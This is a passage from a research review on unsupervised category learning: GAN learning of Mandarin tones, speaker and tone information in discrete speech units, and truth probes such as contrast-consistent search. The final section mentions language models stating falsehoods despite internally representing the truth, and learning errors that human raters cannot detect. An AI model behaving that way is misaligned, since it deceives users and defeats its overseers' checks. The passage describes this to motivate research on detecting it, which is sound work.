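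The measurement may be part of the problem. Schenck and Beguš discarded any F0 value above 350 Hz, whereas Li and colleagues allowed values up to 500 Hz for their female Mandarin speaker. If the women-only network generated pitches above 350 Hz, the analysis excluded the highest parts of its tones.

Training on one sex is also an imperfect control, because it reduces the number of speakers from six to three, and three speakers fit four codes less well. Four equally used codes that depended only on the speaker could convey at most 1.67 of the 2 bits with six equally common speakers, but only 1.19 with three. The men-only network may therefore have done better because it had fewer speakers rather than because they were all men. But the women-only network also had three speakers and still failed, so this explanation is doubtful too.

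### Tests that could settle it

Schenck and Beguš report no comparison of the codes with the speakers, but Tone Perfect contains everything needed for one. They left 906 recordings out of training, each with a known speaker, syllable and tone. The Q-network could assign codes to these recordings, as Beguš and Zhou had it do with English words. Tables of the codes against tone, sex, speaker and vowel would then show which of the possible explanations is right:

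| What the codes represent | Bits the Q-network recovers | NMI with tone | NMI with sex | Share of F0 variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 2 | 1 | 0 | Moderate |
| Sex and two pairs of tones | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Large |
| Vowels, or another feature unrelated to tone and sex | 2 | 0 | 0 | Small |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

These are idealized cases, and a real network could fall between them. The only published figure for the all-speaker network, 0.021, is closest to the last two rows.

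Repeating the training with different seeds would be just as useful. Schenck and Beguš report one network for each set of speakers, so the men's advantage could be luck, as good scores often were with the simulated images. Training on different groups of three, such as two men and a woman, would separate the effect of sex from the effect of the number of speakers.

Shifting each speaker's recordings to the same average pitch and training again on all six speakers would be the most direct test of whether pitch differences between speakers kept the network from learning the tones. If the network still failed, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps other features of the voice or the variety of syllables.

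### Pitch inside the network

Schenck and Beguš also examined how the men-only network builds up the pitch of a sound. The generator's convolutional layers turn the code and noise into a progressively longer and more detailed signal. Schenck and Beguš averaged a layer's outputs, stretched the result to the length of the finished sound and measured its F0. This correlated with the F0 of the finished sound at 0.26 for the fourth layer, 0.078 for the third and −0.0042 for the second.

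They conclude that the network represents tonal contrasts in the third and fourth layers but not earlier. A similar network trained on English words had a correlation of 0.53 at the fourth layer. So pitch did not appear earlier in the Mandarin network than in the English one, even though pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin and not in English.

The finding is more about how the early layers represent information from the code than about whether they carry it. The code enters the generator before the first convolutional layer, and each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so any effect of the code on the finished sound must pass through the early layers. These layers evidently don't represent the information as a vibration at the right frequency, but they may represent it in some other way.

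The correlations also don't separate tone from the speaker's voice. A layer that reproduced only the average pitch of each of the three men would correlate positively with the finished sound. Comparing the shapes of the curves after subtracting their averages would test for tone better. Schenck and Beguš do see similarities between the average curves for each code at the different layers, which is some evidence that the fourth layer represents more than the speaker.

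The result for the second layer is also statistically significant but too small to matter. The correlation of −0.0042 (p < 0.01) explains less than 0.002 per cent of the variance, and Schenck and Beguš rightly treat it as no meaningful relationship.

### The comparison with children

The all-speaker network produced a high tone and a falling tone but no clear rising or dipping tone. Schenck and Beguš compare this to a stage in children's learning, since several studies found that children produce the high and falling tones correctly before the rising tone, and the dipping tone last. *Atypical patterns of tone production in tone-language-speaking children with autism* cites a similar order from earlier research, in which the high tone is easiest, followed by the falling tone and then the other two.

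*Phonetic complexity affects children's Mandarin tone production accuracy in disyllabic words* (Wong and Strange, 2017) reports conflicting findings on the age and order in which children learn the tones. One study found almost no errors in 129 children, some only 18 months old. In many early studies, though, a single person who knew which word the child meant judged the tones. Wong and Strange filtered the recordings so that judges could hear the pitch but not the word, and found that even six-year-olds had not mastered the tones. Studies using this method agree that tone 3 is particularly hard for three-year-olds.

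Children's errors may also have a different cause from the network's. Wong and Strange link them to immature control of the larynx, because children made more mistakes when the pitch had to change in more complex ways. Schenck and Beguš recognise that a ciwGAN has no larynx, and suggest that the network had trouble with tones 2 and 3 because they sound alike, especially in isolation, where both end with a rise. This is plausible, but which tones a model confuses depends on the recordings. In Chen and colleagues' connected speech, the classifier did best on tone 3, at 98.4 per cent. In the table from Li and colleagues, where most syllables came from longer words, tone 3 shared a cluster mainly with tone 4.

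The resemblance could also be a coincidence. Four tones form six possible pairs, so a network that learned two tones at random would learn tones 1 and 4 one time in six. This is a realistic possibility, given that there was a single training run and the codes explained 2.1 per cent of the variance. Schenck and Beguš also report only the finished network, which doesn't show whether learning these two tones is an early stage. Tests at intervals during training could show whether the high and falling tones come first and whether the others follow.

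Human listeners may also start with an advantage over the network. Li, Tang and colleagues recorded activity directly from the auditory cortex of 11 Mandarin speakers during brain surgery. Of the 541 recording sites that responded to speech, pitch relative to the speaker's range had a distinct effect at 112, and absolute pitch at only 42. Four English speakers who listened to Mandarin also showed responses to relative pitch, so adjusting for the speaker's range doesn't seem to depend on knowing a tone language. The study tested only adults, but if infants process pitch in a similar way, they have already solved part of the problem that the all-speaker network faced.

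### Extracting pitch before clustering

The network in the experiment by Li and colleagues had far less opportunity to learn something other than tone. They used 400 Mandarin words, all spoken by one woman, and divided them into syllables by hand. They extracted each syllable's F0 contour at 40 equally spaced points and scaled the pitch to between 0 and 1 according to the speaker's range. These steps removed the syllables' consonants, vowels, loudness and length before the network received the data.

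The network was an autoencoder, with an encoder and a decoder like those of a VAE. The decoder turned the centre of each of the four Mandarin clusters into a typical contour for that cluster, and the four contours closely resembled the four tones. This success is clearer than the men-only ciwGAN's because Li and colleagues also compared each syllable's cluster with its actual tone.

The success probably came mostly from preparing the data, which isolated the pitch and held the speaker fixed. Even a k-means baseline that used only the average pitch and slope of each contour came close to finding the tones. Its NMI for the first syllables of words was 0.829, against 0.846 for the autoencoder.

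With only one speaker, a syllable's position in the word became a nuisance factor. A syllable's pitch depends partly on the preceding tone, and pitch tends to fall over an utterance. When Li and colleagues included later syllables, the autoencoder's NMI fell to 0.753.

A syllable's position obscures its tone more in Cantonese, where a mid-level tone late in a phrase can have the same pitch as a low-level tone at the beginning. Li and colleagues found five clusters for the six tones in recordings of one man. The largest cluster contained 109 low-falling, 105 low-level and 59 mid-level syllables. NMI was 0.463 for all syllables and 0.575 for first syllables.

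The preparation also limits what the method can discover. Sampling every syllable at 40 points removes its length, so the clusters cannot reflect a contrast that depends on length. The designers must already know that pitch matters and where each syllable begins and ends. A ciwGAN has to learn from the sound wave that pitch matters, so it failed at a much harder task than the one the autoencoder succeeded at. Keeping each syllable's contour whole also helped the autoencoder. *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) found that clustering speech in short, separate frames degrades tone.

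Li and colleagues point out that no analysis of sound alone can determine whether two contours are the same tone. Linguists count two tones as different if exchanging them can turn one word into another, which depends on meaning. Cantonese has three short tones that occur only in syllables ending in *p*, *t* or *k*. Some linguists count them as separate tones, for a total of nine, and others treat them as variants of three of the other six. A clustering method with access to length might separate the short tones, which would be a success or an error depending on which description the designers had chosen.

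## Speech sounds: clusters that drop the speaker and may lose the tone

The autoencoder that found the Mandarin tones received only pitch. Most systems that learn speech without transcripts receive the whole recording, including the speaker's voice and the background noise. Their designers want categories that match speech sounds, such as *b* or *ee*. The worry that categories would track the speaker instead turned out to be a fairly small problem, and simple methods made it smaller. But the same categories lose much of the tone in languages where tone distinguishes words.

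### From recordings to numbered units

These systems usually work in two stages. First, a neural network divides the recording into frames of one or two hundredths of a second and describes each frame with several hundred numbers, called features. Then k-means sorts the frames into, say, 50 or 500 clusters, and the system replaces each frame with its cluster's number, called a discrete speech unit. Many systems also merge repeats, so that 7, 7, 7, 30, 30, 4 becomes 7, 30, 4. A language model can learn from these sequences as if they were text, even for a language that has no writing system.

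The network learns its features by predicting one part of a recording from another. In contrastive predictive coding (CPC), it uses earlier frames to tell the true later frame from false candidates. In HuBERT, a widely used model, it predicts the cluster numbers of hidden stretches of the recording. Identifying the speech sounds helps with both tasks, so designers hope the clusters will match those sounds.

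Learned units match speech sounds only loosely. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (Abdullah, Shaik and colleagues, 2023) compared English speech sounds with units from two models that learn their units during training. No sound had a unit to itself. In the English model, the units for one sound had an average entropy of 3.97 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 16 units. The match is closer from unit to sound. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier, 2025) found that k-means units tend to specialise in one speech sound or a few similar ones. Because a sound can have several units, which one is used could also depend on the speaker.

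### The ABX test

The ABX test measures how well features or units separate speech sounds. It needs labelled test recordings but no trained classifier. Let A and X be two recordings of the same type, such as the syllable *beg*, and let B be a recording of another type, such as *bag*. The features pass if X is closer to A than to B. For a set C of such triples, Poli, Chemla and Dupoux (2025), in *fastabx*, define the score as

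D = (1/|C|) Σ [1 if d(a, x) < d(b, x), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise]

where d is the distance between two recordings after the program has aligned their frames. The error rate is 1 − D, and guessing gives 50 per cent.

In the within-speaker test, all three recordings come from one person, while in the across-speaker test, A and B come from one person and X from another. The invented pitch recordings show why the across-speaker test is harder. If X is a woman's low tone at 190 Hz, and A and B are a man's low and high tones at 100 and 140 Hz, then X is 90 Hz from the right tone and only 50 Hz from the wrong one, so comparing pitches gives the wrong answer. It gives the right answer for the woman's high tone, and over all pairings of a man with a woman the error rate is 50 per cent. The error rate within one speaker would be zero, and subtracting each speaker's average pitch makes it zero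 across speakers too.

### Subtracting the average of an utterance

van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, tried a similar subtraction on CPC features. They reasoned that the speaker stays the same throughout an utterance while the speech sounds change quickly, so the average of all the frames should mostly reflect the speaker. It did. Comparing these averages was enough to identify 95.8 per cent of utterances from 40 speakers, compared with 59.8 per cent for averages of standard acoustic features.

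They then normalised each feature z by its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the utterance:

z′ = (z − μ) / σ

To see what information remained, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal features as input. Each probe had to identify the speech sound, the speaker or the speaker's sex from a single frame. Guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time for the speaker and about half the time for the speaker's sex.

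| Probe and input | Speech sound | Speaker | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, original features | 75.7% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
| Linear, normalised features | 77.0% | 14.8% | 55.3% |
| Nonlinear, original features | 80.1% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Nonlinear, normalised features | 79.7% | 89.0% | 98.1% |
| Linear, 50 clusters | 46.6% | 3.4% | 53.5% |
| Linear, 50 clusters of normalised features | 48.5% | 3.1% | 50.9% |

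The linear probe suggests that normalisation removed most of the information about the speaker, but the nonlinear probe shows that most of it remained. A linear probe multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so it works well when one speaker's features are consistently higher or lower than another's. Normalisation removes these differences, but not differences in how features combine. Suppose two features are each 1 half the time and −1 the other half, and they have the same sign for one speaker and opposite signs for another. Each feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both speakers, so normalisation changes nothing. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a nonlinear probe can multiply the features and identify the speaker every time.

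The clusters contained hardly any information about the speaker even before normalisation. The probe identified the speaker only 3.4 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, so the feared mismatch was small. Normalisation still reduced the clusters' across-speaker ABX error from 8.26 to 6.56 per cent, but it made almost no difference to the error for the features themselves (4.18 against 4.12 per cent).

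One likely reason is that k-means draws sharp borders, so a slightly unusual voice can move a frame into the cluster of a similar sound. Two people saying the same syllable then get different units, but the cluster number is still a poor clue to who is speaking because the cluster also contains other people's frames. The within-speaker error also fell, from 6.38 to 5.38 per cent, so normalisation must have done more than align different voices.

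Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, found a more precise way to remove the speaker. They averaged the features for each speaker and each speech sound, then calculated the main directions in which these averages varied. The speaker directions were nearly at right angles to the directions for speech sounds. One can therefore remove a speaker direction v, a vector of length 1, with little effect on the sounds:

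z′ = z − (z · v)v

The method reduced the across-speaker error of a large CPC model from 4.11 to 3.80 per cent, using directions from 251 other speakers. Subtracting the utterance's mean reduced it only to 4.03 per cent. Finding the directions requires recordings labelled by speaker, but no transcripts. In a comparison with known speakers, scaling the variance after subtracting the mean slightly increased the across-speaker error.

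It is unclear why these features contain information about the speaker at all, and Liu and colleagues leave the question open. The false candidates in this CPC training came from the same speaker as the true frame, so recognising the voice could not help the model reject them.

### Small traces that add up

A single frame is a weak test of whether units reveal the speaker, because a listener or a language model receives hundreds of them. Sicherman and Adi (2023), in *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling*, tested both single frames and many frames together. They first scored individual units against labels using the V-measure, a form of normalised mutual information, on a scale from 0 to 100. With 100 clusters, HuBERT's units scored 45.5 for speech sound, 1.4 for speaker and 0.2 for sex. Clusters of standard acoustic features scored 8.7, 11.5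 and 4.0, so the learned features account for much of HuBERT's advantage.

However, a small network given all the units of an utterance identified the speaker 48 per cent of the time with 100 HuBERT clusters and 65 per cent with 200. The exact figures may be unreliable, because Sicherman and Adi describe training on one part of the LibriSpeech corpus and testing on another, and the two parts share no speakers.

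The two results can both be true. Suppose one of two speakers produces a certain unit in 60 per cent of frames and the other in 40 per cent. NMI between unit and speaker is then only 0.03, and guessing the speaker from one frame is right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 100 independent frames, however, is right about 98 per cent of the time. Real frames are not independent, so more would be needed, but even short utterances contain hundreds.

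Sicherman and Adi also tried starting with 2,000 clusters and merging similar ones. With 200 final HuBERT clusters, their best method reduced the across-speaker ABX error from 7.49 to 6.07 per cent, but lowered speaker identification only from 65 to 63 per cent. Units can therefore become more consistent across speakers while still revealing who is speaking.

Some researchers had claimed that k-means separates information about speech sounds from information about the speaker. *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units* (Yeh and Tang, 2024) tested this by comparing HuBERT's features, their k-means units and the remainder, which is each frame's features minus the mean of its cluster. If the claim were true, the remainder should contain information about the speaker but not about the sounds.

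| Input to the probe | Error for speech sounds | Error in F0 | Error in verifying speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT features, layer 9 | 7.3% | 41.0 Hz | 6.5% |
| k-means units | 23.4% | 72.9 Hz | 21.5% |
| Remainder | 8.3% | 41.7 Hz | 7.3% |

The remainder was almost as good as the original features for all three purposes. The units also identified speakers with an error well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. So k-means makes speech sounds prominent in the units, but it doesn't divide the information neatly between the units and the remainder.

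### Training a model to ignore the voice

Another approach is to change the features before clustering them. *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering* (Chang, Liu and Glass, 2023) does this with altered copies of recordings, much as *Elastic-InfoGAN* did with rotated digits. Its method, speaker-invariant clustering (Spin), changes the voice in a recording by scaling its pitch and its formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. The model assigns each frame of both versions to a cluster and is trained to predict the altered version's clusters from the original, and vice versa. A further step spreads the frames over all the clusters, because otherwise the model could succeed by putting every frame in one cluster.

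Chang and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of HuBERT, which took 45 minutes on one graphics processor. The average ABX error fell from 4.22 to 3.00 per cent. A classifier using the last layer could identify only about 10 per cent of speakers. Poli and colleagues confirmed the effect by reversing the ABX test so that A and X shared a speaker instead of a sound. Spin made the features worse at matching speakers, as intended.

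Spin trains a model to ignore pitch, at least partly, among other things. That is reasonable for English, but because Chang and colleagues used English, their tests could not detect any harm to tones.

Newer models build similar steps into their main training. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) presents SpidR 2.0, which learns units during training without a separate k-means step. One copy of the network receives the full recording, normalises its features over time and assigns each frame to a unit. Another copy receives the recording with parts hidden and predicts those units. Features from SpidR 2.0's best layer have ABX errors of 2.54 per cent within speakers and 3.13 per cent across them, compared with 3.53 and 4.31 for its predecessor. Over eight runs with different seeds, the standard deviation of the best layer's ABX error was a tenth of the predecessor's.

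For English speech sounds, a change of speaker now adds little more than half a percentage point to the error rate. But Higuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explicitly preserve prosody (the pitch, rhythm and loudness of speech).

### Tone before and after clustering

The features of self-supervised models contain information about tone. de la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024), in *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, found that one such model, wav2vec 2.0, represents tone most strongly in the middle third of its layers. Osakuade and King (2024), in *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?*, tested whether k-means clustering preserves this information. They used Mandarin recordings of 400 speakers and recordings of one speaker of Yorùbá, a Nigerian language with three tones. Classifiers had to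 identify each vowel or its tone from either the features or units from 200 clusters. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed items and false identifications.

| Language and model | Vowel, from features | Vowel, from units | Tone, from features | Tone, from units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, HuBERT trained on Mandarin | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Mandarin, HuBERT trained on English | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
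| Yorùbá, multilingual XLS-R | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Yorùbá, HuBERT trained on English | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.49 |

In Mandarin, clustering clearly harmed tone more than vowels. In Yorùbá, with XLS-R, the tone and vowel scores both fell by 0.37, so the loss was more general. Training on the right language raised the unit-based tone scores by only 0.03 or 0.04, which suggests the main problem is the clustering.

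Osakuade and King also checked whether the order of the units encoded tone. They counted how many insertions, deletions and replacements would turn one vowel's units into another's. Vowels with the same tone were no more alike by this measure than vowels with different tones.

The two researchers returned to the question in 2026 with *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, using 500 clusters. For Mandarin, clustering left the vowel score at 0.99 but reduced the tone score from 0.94 to 0.70. For Yorùbá, it reduced the vowel score from 0.97 to 0.95 and the tone score from 0.92 to 0.77. This time the clusters clearly preserved vowels better than tone in both languages.

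The later scores are higher partly because the test changed. The later classifiers received each cluster's mean features, which show how similar two clusters are, instead of just the cluster's number. Even with unclustered features from the same recordings and the same Mandarin model, the score for Mandarin tone rose from 0.79 to 0.94. Both papers find that clustering degrades tone information, but their scores can't be compared directly.

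### Why k-means keeps the vowel

Osakuade and King's explanation is that vowels and consonants cause much more variation in the features than tone does. K-means then splits the data by these larger differences first, as it split the invented pitches by sex. In another invented example, frames differ by 10 units between two vowels, by 4 depending on the neighbouring consonant and by 2 between two tones, in three perpendicular directions. All eight combinations are equally common. With two clusters, splitting by vowel leaves a mean squared distance from the cluster centre of 2² + 1² = 5, while splitting by tone leaves 5² + 2² = 29. With four clusters, splitting by vowel and consonant leaves 1, while splitting by vowel and tone leaves 4. K-means fully separates the two tones only when there are eight clusters.

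Each additional source of variation larger than tone multiplies the number of clusters needed, which would explain why adding clusters helps so slowly. In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, going from 1,000 to 5,000 clusters raised the Mandarin tone score from 0.80 to 0.87, and even 10,000 clusters did not match the original features.

More clusters also make the units harder for a language model to predict. Labrak and colleagues found that the average surprise per unit rose from 2.05 with 500 clusters to 4.01 with 2,500 in their smallest language model (135 million parameters), but only from 2.21 to 2.67 in a model with 360 million parameters. Some increase is unavoidable, since guessing at random among five times as many units raises the surprise by ln 5 = 1.61. Extra clusters may therefore make prediction only modestly harder for larger models.

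The units do keep some pitch information. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) raised the pitch of single words in English recordings by 15 per cent. With 100 clusters from HuBERT's tenth layer, 5.9 per cent of the units in the word changed. Fewer changed when they raised the pitch of the whole utterance by the same amount. Three of the four models they tested behaved this way, so those models' units depend more on pitch relative to the rest of the utterance than on absolute pitch. Tones also depend on relative pitch, but a response this weak would not make them easy to identify.

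### Which remedies helped

*Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* compares several ways to keep more of the tone, each using 500 codes in total. Residual k-means first averages the features over each vowel and sorts the averages into 50 clusters, roughly one per speech sound. It then subtracts the cluster's mean from each average, which should make tone more prominent, and sorts what is left into 450 more clusters. Neural quantisers instead learn codes from which a network can reconstruct the features. Some also work in stages, each encoding what the previous ones missed.

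| Method | Mandarin vowel | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá vowel | Yorùbá tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| k-means, 500 clusters | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| k-means on the average of each vowel | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Neural quantiser, one stage | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Neural quantiser, four stages of 125 codes | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
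| Residual k-means, frame by frame | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Residual k-means, by whole vowels | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Four stages worked best for Mandarin, and residual k-means worked best for Yorùbá. Both recovered part of the loss but still fell far short of the original features.

The comparison also favours methods with several stages, because they can encode more information per frame. Ordinary k-means gives each frame one of 500 codes, which is at most log₂ 500 = 9.0 bits. Residual k-means gives it two codes, with 50 × 450 = 22,500 possible combinations, or 14.5 bits. Four stages of 125 codes allow 27.9 bits. Ordinary k-means with 5,000 clusters uses at most 12.3 bits and reached 0.87 for Mandarin tone, higher than any method in the table. The advantage of working in stages is therefore a smaller vocabulary, though it requires more codes per frame.

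Another drawback of residual k-means is that it requires the start and end times of each vowel, which the researchers obtained by aligning the recordings with transcripts. For a language without transcripts, they suggest using segments of fixed length or boundaries that a program finds, but they tested neither.

Onda and colleagues found two simpler ways to make units more sensitive to pitch. One was to run k-means on emotional speech instead of neutral reading. With 100 clusters, the share of HuBERT units that changed with the pitch of a word rose from 5.9 to 7.1 per cent. But the average difference between two speakers' units for the same sentence also rose, from 41 to 47 per cent. The second way was to average each frame's features with those of its neighbours. With 2,000 clusters and windows of 9 or 11 frames, this made the units more sensitive to pitch and less sensitive to the speaker.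 The researchers did not test whether a classifier could identify tones from either kind of unit.

Labels are the more direct solution. In *ToneUnit*, Tao, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that Mandarin speech generated from k-means units often had the right syllable but the wrong tone. They then retrained their model to predict transcripts with tone marks from its units. A speech recogniser's character error rate on the generated speech fell from 25.8 to 12.9 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent on the original recordings. One hour of labelled speech was enough to reach 15.0 per cent. Tao and colleagues did not try the same training without tone marks, so some of the improvement may have come from clearer vowels and consonants. But after retraining, the model did assign different units to different tones of the same vowel.

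### How averaging affects the height of a tone

Normalisation by utterance can remove tone too, if the utterance is short. The pitch of a syllable with tone i from speaker s is

F0(t) = aₛ + hᵢ + cᵢ(t)

Here aₛ is the speaker's usual pitch, hᵢ is the tone's height relative to it, and cᵢ(t) is the pitch movement within the syllable, which averages zero. The mean over one syllable is aₛ + hᵢ, so subtracting it leaves only the movement. A long utterance contains many tones, whose heights average roughly the same value h̄ each time. Subtracting the utterance's mean therefore leaves roughly hᵢ − h̄ + cᵢ(t), which still includes the tone's height.

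In the invented pitch recordings, subtracting each recording's own mean would turn all eight pitches into 0, removing the tone along with the speaker. Subtracting the speaker's mean worked because that mean included both a low tone and a high one. The same arithmetic applies to any neural network feature that rises or falls by a constant amount with the height of the tone.

The damage depends on the language. On the five-level scale, Mandarin's high tone (55) becomes a flat line at 0, its rising tone (35) goes from −1 to 1, and its falling tone (51) goes from 2 to −2. These are still easy to tell apart. Yorùbá tones are mostly level, so high and low tones would both become flat lines at 0. Scaling the variance would also make a small rise identical to a large one and enlarge slight wobbles in a level tone.

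Longer recordings reduce the problem gradually. If the heights of successive tones are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the mean over n syllables still has a standard deviation of σ/√n due to tone. That is half of σ for four syllables and a quarter for 16. The recordings that Schenck and Beguš used for their ciwGAN networks each contain one syllable, so normalising them would require averaging over many recordings of the same speaker.

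Clustering the average of each vowel has the opposite effect, since it keeps the pitch's height and discards its movement. This fits the results in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, where averaging reduced the score for Mandarin tone from 0.70 to 0.57 but barely changed the score for Yorùbá. The Yorùbá recordings all came from one speaker, though, so a high tone always meant a high pitch in hertz. With several speakers, the averages might no longer be enough to tell the tones apart.

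## True and false statements: a probe that finds someone's opinion

A language model can produce a false sentence even when its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, contain enough information to show that the sentence is false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) give several reasons this might happen. A model that imitates human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to keep users engaged may write things that are compelling but false. If people rate the answers during training, the model may learn to make errors that the raters can't detect.

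Researchers would like to read what a model takes to be true from its activations. They can train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, but those people may be wrong or, on hard enough questions, may not know the answer. Burns and colleagues looked for a way to sort statements without labels. Their method has no generator. It leaves an already trained language model unchanged and draws a boundary through its activations, and the two sides of that boundary are the learned categories. The intended categories are true and false, but there are many other ways to divide the same statements in two based on the activations.

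### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes/no questions. The program completes each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations at the end of each text. One text in each pair is true and the other is false, but the program has no information about which is which.

The texts also differ in their last word, and a clustering method would probably find that difference first. The program therefore subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the activation of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" activation from the activation of each "No" text. Subtracting each speaker's average pitch removed the differences between speakers in the same way.

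A linear probe then turns the normalised activations φ of a text into a probability that the text is true:

p = σ(θ · φ + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, gets smaller as the lower of the two probabilities approaches 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

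To answer a question, the program averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and outputs "yes" if the average is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which of the two categories is "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the answers both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

The confidence loss also assumes that every question has a definite answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested other two-way truth probes on statements labelled neither true nor false, and the probes often confidently classified them as true or false. The designer has to supply a third category, just as they have to choose the number of clusters in k-means.

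### The argument from negation

Burns and colleagues argue that truth has a special structure because the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no. They expect few other features in a language model to be consistent under negation in this way. If they are right, a probe that is consistent and confident has probably found truth, even though nobody defined truth for it.

CCS was tested on six language models and ten collections of questions, including film reviews to classify as positive or negative. It was compared with direct questioning, which takes the answer the model assigned the higher probability, after correcting for any general bias towards one answer. Leaving out one model that had been trained on most of the test collections, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, direct questioning 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained with labels 83.7 per cent. The difference between CCS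 and direct questioning ranged from a gain of 12.7 percentage points for T5 to a loss of 2.2 for RoBERTa. The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for direct questioning.

Two further results bear more directly on truth. In the first, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This misled only one model, UnifiedQA. Its accuracy under direct questioning fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8. They add that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. In the second, probes trained on one collection also worked on others. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 per cent across the collections, which would be hard to explain if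 it had learned something specific to reviews.

One comparison in the same paper weakens the argument. For each pair, the researchers subtracted one text's activations from the other's and found the direction in which these differences varied most (the top principal component). They then sorted the questions by whether they fell above or below zero along that direction. This method averaged 70.1 per cent without a consistency loss, so the success may come mostly from the pairs rather than from the special structure of truth.

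### Two theorems

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that negation consistency does not single out truth at all. Take any yes/no property of the questions, and let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now define a probe by

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. No probe can achieve a lower loss, and the averaged answer is h.

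For example, let h be whether the question mentions an animal:

| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is grass green? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This probe assigns complete certainty to the statements that cats are reptiles and that grass isn't green, yet its loss is perfect, because the loss checks only that it never accepts both a statement and its negation. Like the two descriptions of the pictures in the coin example, the probe's rule and the rule for truth have the same form. A text is true when its last word matches the correct answer, and the animal probe accepts a text when its last word matches h.

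The second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Given any trained probe and any property, one can replace both of the probe's probabilities by 1 minus themselves wherever its answer disagrees with the property, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The probe now answers according to the chosen property, and its loss is the same as before. The original confidence loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, so this result requires Farquhar and colleagues' small correction, which rewards both.

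A low loss is therefore no evidence that a probe has found truth. Burns and colleagues ran the training ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which may help find a well-trained probe but can't help find one that tracks truth. Farquhar and colleagues call their own result analogous to the impossibility theorem for simulated images.

Both theorems leave open which probe training will find. The probe in the table might not be possible as a weighted sum of activations if the model doesn't represent the necessary combination of animal and last word. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to find out what happens in practice.

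### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice

They used three language models: T5-11B, a version of it trained to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and the larger Chinchilla-70B. They ran CCS, the principal-component method and k-means with two clusters, each with 50 seeds, and reported every run. The main results below are for Chinchilla.

In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. All three methods had classified the reviews well with ordinary prompts, but the added words reduced their accuracy on sentiment to 50 per cent, which is chance. K-means and the principal-component method separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. Many of the CCS probes did the same with 100 per cent accuracy, but others, which differed only in their random starting weights,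 did not.

The activations still contained the review's sentiment, and a probe trained with labels could find it, so the mismatch was not due to lost information. The result varied with the model and the task. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected by the added words, and when Chinchilla's task was to identify the topic of a text, k-means and the principal-component method still mostly found the topic.

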